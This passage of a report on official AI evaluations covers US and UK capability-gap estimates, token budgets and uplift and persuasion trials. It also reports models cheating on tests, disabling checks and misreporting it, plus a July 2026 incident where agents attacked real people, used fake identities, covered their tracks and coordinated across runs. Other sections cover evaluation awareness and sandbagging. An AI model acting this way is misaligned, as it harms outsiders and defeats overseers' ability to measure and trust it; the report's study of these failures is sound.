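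| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

The two governments' estimates agree most closely when they test the same model on the same kind of skill, as they did with GLM-5.2 in cyber. Their headline figures differ mostly because they cover different domains and models. UK AISI's lower bound of four months is for GLM-5.2, which was released about two months after V4 Pro and was a better model.

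Within a domain, the size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it trailed by 34. This may be because developers train towards public tests, or because the answers are in the training data. But V4 Pro also trailed by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the type of task probably explains some of the pattern, with Chinese models weaker at long and unfamiliar tasks than at the kinds of problem that benchmarks have covered for years.

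CAISI weights all domains equally, which adds to the effect. Among the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only test of cyber skills, so each counts for far more than any one of the three mathematics sets. V4 Pro's scores on both are among its worst. CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks on V4 Pro and estimated its score from those.

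Both institutes date models by their release, but Z.ai probably releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on the Chinese laboratories. If so, the gap between the laboratories is wider than the gap between their released models. The public release date is still the right one to use for defenders worried about what attackers can download.

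The token limits in the US and UK tests are hard to compare because CAISI weights tokens by type. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives 400,000 new ones, and has a total input of 20 million because it keeps rereading its own record. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000, or 692,000, which is within CAISI's limit. CAISI's limit was therefore not necessarily the smaller one. UK AISI also found the same closest matches when it raised its limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

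The price of the same token budget also varies greatly between models. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. This would help if the model sometimes succeeded, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time. CAISI found a smaller price gap because it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

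### Objections to the American figures

CAISI's official duties include defending American interests abroad, and a wide gap makes American companies look better. The agency also wrote some of the tests, and outsiders cannot check PortBench. In one chart, the agency shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported next to only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged.

CAISI took several steps that partly address this concern. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well, and it published the mathematics results in which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. To rule out a faulty installation, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The developers have the opposite interest, in making their models look strong. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between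 that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

However, committing to a set of tests in advance does not make the set fair. Better evidence comes from testers with other incentives. UK AISI used its own cyber tasks and matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model, but it works closely with CAISI, so its result is not a fully independent check. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months is also similar. No comparable outside check exists for CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap across all domains, so that figure deserves less confidence than the cyber estimates.

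Even a neutral agency would have trouble expressing the gap as one number of months, because it depends on what is measured. Kimi K3 was five months behind by its average of 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It was three months behind by another measure, finishing the range in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic three months earlier. Its lag on ExploitBench can't yet be dated, because it failed on all 41 tasks to gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

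A single figure is still useful for planning. A company deciding how quickly to repair its systems needs an estimate of when stronger tools will spread, and a rough one is better than none. But it should use the estimate for the capability that puts it at risk. For such a company, CAISI's separate cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 is more useful than its overall estimate, which includes mathematics tests on which all the leading models score near or above 95%.

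### What two House chairs made of Chinese models

In November 2026, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, examined why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It attributed the models' spread to cost, customization and "near-frontier performance", and found that the United States lacks a competitive alternative. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs drew on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

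The companies' accounts show why a lag of several months does little to deter them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts and to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Such work does not require the best model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

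The official tests support the chairs' claim that Chinese models are cheap and fairly close to the frontier. They cannot settle another of the report's findings, that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, because a benchmark score doesn't show where an ability came from. The chairs also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. CAISI's hijacking tests are relevant to this, but the results are mixed. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other open-weight models but less well than American closed ones. The committees themselves say that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

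The chairs compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. They recommend building American open-weight models, tracking where Chinese ones are in use, sharing information on threats and penalizing illicit extraction. The title of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), goes further than the evidence. Chinese state media had already dismissed the inquiry in August, when Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) cited industry experts who called it politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

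## Why official test results can mislead

Official test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may score too high if it was exposed to the answers beforehand, or too low if it runs out of computing budget during the test. As a result, a government may restrict a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one.

### Memorised answers and easy tests

Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, some of which contains benchmark questions with their answers. A model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and it raises scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a set and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It gets the memorised fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 68%. A stronger model that can solve 90% would score 92% if it had memorised the same fifth. Contamination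 can therefore also make the difference between two models look smaller than it is, in this case 24 points instead of 30.

Testers seldom see a developer's training data, so they usually have to infer contamination from the scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by far more on the American centre's private software test than on a public one, which hints at contamination, though the type of task probably explains some of the difference. Testers usually try to prevent contamination by keeping tests private, but outsiders then cannot check them.

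Tests also become less informative once models can solve nearly all the tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If the weaker of two models solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it 91% of the time, and the difference is easy to detect. If the weaker model already succeeds 96% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99.6% of the time, and the same advantage is hard to detect. An easy test therefore understates both the best model's ability and its lead. Testers respond by writing harder tasks, but models may soon solve those too. For example, some models already solve UK AISI's Zero Energy range every time, so it can't be used to rank them.

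### Computing limits

A model may fail a task only because testers stopped it too soon. In 2026 UK AISI tested frontier models with a wide range of token budgets on cyber skills, software, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of the short cyber tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software benchmarks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

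A fixed token limit penalises long tasks most. The institute estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. An agent with 2.5 million tokens can therefore finish short tasks but runs out partway through long ones, even if it has the skill for both. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the frontier time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14, measured at an 80% success rate.

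The lower token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower limit, as the institute estimated in February, they would double about every three months at the higher one. This conversion is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

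The most useful token budget for a test depends on which attackers matter to the people using the results. A police force worried about petty criminals needs to know what a model can do for a few pounds, while an intelligence agency has to consider attackers who would pay for a billion tokens. The AI Security Institute now tests at several budgets and wants evaluators to report how scores change across the full range. It is also trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones, and to find the budget beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete new tasks. That budget may be large, since the institute and the security firm Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical cyber tests allow.

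Software faults and refusals lower scores too. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and faulty tool use in a review of 6,390 transcripts. A pass rate counts these as failures, although neither shows that the model lacks the skill. This is why AISI increasingly analyses transcripts as well as scores.

### Cheating

Transcripts also show that some of a model's successes come from cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. According to CyberScoop, the July 2026 study covered OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4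 at 14.1%. The institute used an AI monitor to find the attempts, and it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not generally cheat more often. The institute concludes that how a company trains a model strongly influences how much it cheats.

Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the testing software for the answer. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model tried to reach the institute's testing infrastructure from an outside service, but it did no damage.

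When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

An attempt to cheat inflates a test result only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them. But it reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the American centre searched past transcripts for successful cheating.

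| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass them | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Crashed the server and ignored the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these shares are too small to change a ranking, but 4.8% could reverse the order of two closely matched models if only one cheats. Hamin and Edelman recommend using AI tools to help people review transcripts, closing loopholes in the tasks, and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. They also want evaluators to agree on what an agent may use in each benchmark.

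### The July 2026 incident

A week after publishing its cheating study, Britain's AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and found that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent had used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

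Agents also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This link between runs is a problem for the statistics as well as for safety, because testers normally treat separate runs as independent attempts.

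Investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. No agent broke out of its isolated environment, and the institute found no resulting harm, though in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

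The agents did these things to solve the challenge. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed to be told.

Even a very large review of test transcripts can miss serious behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but overlooked the set of transcripts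 that contained the fourth.

AISI has since tightened its procedures. Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, and monitoring can flag or block actions during a run. The institute also said it would start checking that each task can be solved by the intended route and audit past tests for behaviour it had missed. A human attacker would have full internet access, so the internet controls could make the tests less realistic and lower agents' scores.

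In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on preventing and handling such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The events at UK AISI would qualify even though the institute had not spelled out the limits. The same actions would not qualify if an attacker had tricked the agent into them.

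The agencies advise organisations to give agents only the access they need, tell them the limits of the task and restrict network connections to an approved list where possible. Organisations should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often. After an incident, they should strengthen containment before restarting, contact the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. UK AISI notified GitHub, the platform where the agent submitted the code, before publishing its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The American practices do not require anyone to take either step.

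### Tests that a model recognises

The institute could not be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this by recreating the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

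Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is in a test. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. In research for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure does not measure how sure the model was or whether it acted differently as a result.

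Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model connect its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

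How accurate a test is depends heavily on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real use, the rate there will be about 9.6%, seven times as high. If suspicion did not change its behaviour, the two rates would be the same, however often it suspected a test.

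Signs of improvement can also mislead. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up work on the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether they did so because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

Making tests harder to recognise is difficult. In an exercise that AISI reported in April 2026, engineers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. It still identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

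Governments and companies could rely less on tests and more on monitoring models in use, but monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from pre-release tests of models that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

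### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score would then be too low. UK AISI's search of more than 2,700 transcripts found no model that reasoned openly about doing this. If the search missed nothing and the transcripts were independent, open sandbagging would occur in at most about 0.1% of runs, with 95% confidence. Models could still sandbag without saying so, since in the cheating study they often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning.

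AISI has also tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding an ability and another tries to identify the ones that are. In principle, testers can expose a hidden ability by briefly training the model on correct answers, because a model that already has the skill should improve very quickly. This training requires deeper access than developers often give.

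### Making results comparable

Two institutes can avoid all these errors and still get different scores because they chose different budgets, tools or rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to reduce such differences. Its members are public bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

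When several institutes run the same tasks on the same model, any difference in their results beyond chance must come from how they set up, ran or graded the tests. A joint exercise that AISI reported in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Some institutes also work in pairs. Britain and the United States jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and later assessed Kimi K3.

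The network also writes down common practices. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of practices on which members had reached preliminary consensus, along with open questions. In its 2026 guide, for example, the network tells testers to tune a model's set-up on one group of questions and report the score on another. Members continued the work in Seoul in July.

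A common standard for computing budgets will be harder to agree on. UK AISI is sharing its compute findings with international partners, but researchers do not yet know in which fields extra computing reliably improves results, or whether runs with little computing can predict the results of runs with much more. Outside cyber and software work, they also do not know how well the time a person needs for a task predicts the computing an agent needs. Until they know these things, tests with a shared token limit might underestimate some models much more than others.

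The United States also has a political purpose in the network. NIST says the country participates to promote practices that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. China is not a member, so it has no part in setting these standards.

### Which findings survive

Successes are firmer evidence than failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a system which completes a task has conclusively shown that it can do at least that. Testers still need to rule out cheating and memorised answers, and they cannot assume that the ability will carry over to other conditions. With those provisos, Mythos Preview showed that it could carry out a 32-step attack on the simulated network The Last Ones by completing it in three of ten attempts.

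Ten failures would have shown much less. No model the institute tested could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all of them would have failed a test limited to 2.5 million, even those that could finish with more. A failure also goes out of date, because people can give the same model more computing power, better tools or specialist data after its release.

Rapid growth in cyber ability is also a fairly secure finding. The main estimate used a low token limit, which would have hidden progress, and the institute checked its published results for cheating. Exact doubling times and gaps measured in months are less secure because they depend on the token limit and the choice of tasks.

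Bad behaviour in a test is likewise stronger evidence than good behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that real people would suffer. This is strong evidence of an alignment failure, regardless of what else it said about simulations. Good behaviour from Mythos 5.2 is weaker evidence of alignment, because the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers therefore have very few runs that show how it behaves when it does not consider this possibility.

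## Government experiments with human participants

Governments run uplift studies to find out how much an AI model helps the people who use it. In these experiments, some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. Testing the model by itself, however well the test is run, can't measure this, because a user has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the instructions, and might have done just as well with a search engine. A model that scores high on such a test may therefore help its users a great deal or not at all.

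### How an uplift study works

Researchers decide whose abilities concern them, for example adults with no scientific training, and recruit participants from that group. They randomly assign each participant to work with an AI model or in a control condition, often with the internet but no AI. If participants chose for themselves, the AI group might contain more young or motivated people, who would have done better anyway. With random assignment, the groups differ in such ways only by chance. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the graders do not know who had AI.

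Suppose 34 of 100 novices succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed with the internet alone. The difference is 24 percentage points, and the success rate with AI is 3.4 times as high. Researchers often report a third figure, the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of success by the other's. In this example it is (34/66) ÷ (10/90), or about 4.6. All three figures describe the same result, though "4.6 times" sounds far more alarming than "24 points". The same uncertainty can also be expressed as a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 35 points for the difference or 2 to 10 for the odds ratio.

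A ratio also doesn't show how common success was without AI. On a much harder task, perhaps only one internet user in 1,000 would succeed, and the same odds ratio would mean fewer than five in 1,000 succeeding with AI. If 1,000 people tried each task, AI would add 240 successes on the easier one and fewer than four on the harder one. A government worried about a catastrophic attack might still care more about the extra successes on the harder task.

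*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to an AI conversation identifies the effect of the assignment, but not, without further assumptions, the effect of what the two sides said. Participants help shape the conversation, so a therapist and an internet troll may have very different ones with the same rude chatbot. If the novices who sent the most prompts did best, they may just have been the most motivated. A trial can also go wrong if participants in the control group secretly use AI, if more people drop out of one group than the other, or if participants have little reason to try hard.

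The American government is still drafting its advice on these studies. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened comments on the initial public draft of Special Publication 2400-801 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" is the new federal term for AI. The recommendations may change after comments close in February 2027. In the meantime, researchers can borrow from medicine, where the CONSORT standard lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, including how the researchers assigned participants and how many dropped out.

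### Novices and biology

UK AISI has used this design to study whether AI helps people without a scientific background plan laboratory work. Participants had to write the instructions for this work themselves, whereas in AISI's automated tests the model writes them. AISI reports that the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

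The whole interval is well above 1, so AI clearly helped. The gain in percentage points depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of that group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 implies that about 34% would succeed with AI. If half succeeded, it implies just over 80%.

Writing a plan is only one stage of laboratory work, and a novice with good instructions might still fail to carry them out. AISI also studies how using a model affects success in a real laboratory and has said it aims to publish more of those results. They would be a better guide to what novices can do.

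### Persuasion by chatbots and by experts

In UK AISI's persuasion experiments, a model tries to change participants' minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

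The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Personalisation, which many people fear, added less than half a point, while instructing models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in initial training adds about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open-weight model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Controls on the largest models would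 therefore not prevent people with modest resources from using persuasive AI.

The more persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims when told to rely on information, compared with 78% when given other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims, since telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

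A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. The researchers assigned participants to chat with either an AI model or a person, without telling them which. The debaters chose the ten policy issues they expected to argue best, and the top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

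| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

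The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by one point, which could have been due to chance, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked better. It normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI's lead therefore probably comes from how much information it can deliver in a short chat. The lead might be smaller in a face-to-face debate or a doorstep conversation, where speech limits how fast anyone can deliver information.

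In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Because the money was real, this is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but people may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

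Most of the effects faded. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

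### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In both of UK AISI's persuasion studies, researchers chose the topic and paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people might not hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, of Columbia and Yale, tested this directly in a non-government study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

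Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

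Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could not be distinguished from zero (interval −1.6 to 3.7 points), although the covert persuasion's effect on the full three-question scale was just statistically significant.

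This was largely because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to bring it up.

Low exposure does not fully explain the small effect. For people who received the message because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The small effect of such short messages is consistent with UK AISI's finding that AI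 persuades by supplying a lot of information.

The experiment supports UK AISI's results as measurements of the effect of a persuasive conversation, since different researchers found a large effect in another country. But it counts against using those results to predict the effect of a company secretly adjusting its chatbot. A campaign that starts text conversations with voters is closer to UK AISI's set-up, but voters can ignore its messages, and nobody pays them to reply. To estimate the effect on an election, a government would need to know both how many people have such conversations and how persuasive each one is. Anthropic's data, which Velez and colleagues cite, suggest that the number is small for ordinary chatbots, since about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

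The setting was much more natural than a survey, though the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. They also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so the effect on opinions about abortion or immigration might be smaller still. But a shift of one point, if real, could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues changed only the model's instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade, though it would run a greater risk of detection. Even though the covert chatbot's instructions were restrained, participants rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

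### Voters looking for information

People also ask chatbots about politics when nobody is trying to persuade them. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. A question about which sources people had used in the previous four weeks gave a lower figure of 9%.

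In the main experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or an internet search. They rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after the research. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by about the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, two minutes sooner than those who used internet search.

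The best estimate is that chatbots and search were about equally effective, but the result is less precise than the paper's title implies. On the statistical model's scale, research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The finding is still strong evidence against the fear that these chatbots left their users believing more falsehoods than before.

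In a separate experiment with another 1,711 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views. Neither instruction made a detectable difference compared with ordinary GPT-4o. Ordinary GPT-4o also changed people's beliefs, so the experiment measured only what the extra instruction added, and most of the questions concerned facts. The persuasion studies compared a determined advocate with no advocacy at all and measured support for a policy, which may explain why their results differ.

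The research task resembles what a curious voter might do, though the researchers chose the subjects and most voters would probably spend less than 18 minutes on them. The models could not search the web, although many chatbots now can. Luettgau and colleagues also excluded models known for strong political bias, so the result may not apply to those models.

### Productivity at work

In January 2026, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* concluded that many of the questions that matter most for policy had no clear answer in the available evidence. The government had set up an AI and Future of Work Unit partly to produce better research. Working with that unit, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot study of how much AI models raise productivity on common workplace tasks. The institute's *AI and the future of work* describes the study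 as aimed at a representative sample of the British workforce.

This choice of participants is an advantage over studying only programmers or consultants, whose gains may not carry over to other jobs. But a set task leaves out much of a working day. If an employee drafts a letter in half the time but spends the time saved waiting for a manager to approve it, the firm produces no more letters. A task experiment can show that AI speeds up a piece of work, but business and employment data are needed to tell whether the employer gains.

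### Trials of models that are already old

Researchers need months to design, run and publish a trial, and developers release new models in the meantime. The voter study tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and appeared in September 2025, more than a year after the election it concerned. *Science* published the first persuasion study almost seven months after data collection ended. The comparison with expert persuaders included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but by December 2026 UK AISI was reporting cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

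AI's growing popularity also makes it harder to get lasting results from randomised trials, as Wani (2026) points out in *AI RCTs Are Booming*. Search engines now put AI summaries above their links, so a control group that uses "the internet without AI" is increasingly artificial. If researchers let the control group use the summaries, measured uplift may shrink even as models improve, because the control group's tools have improved too.

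Some findings should stay useful longer than others. Both of UK AISI's persuasion studies, which used different models, found a link between the number of factual claims and persuasion, so that link is a better guide to future systems than any particular effect size. Evidence that an older model helped novices also remains relevant, especially if the model is open-weight. Reassuring results go out of date sooner, and the voter study does not show that a later chatbot, trained differently, will be as accurate.

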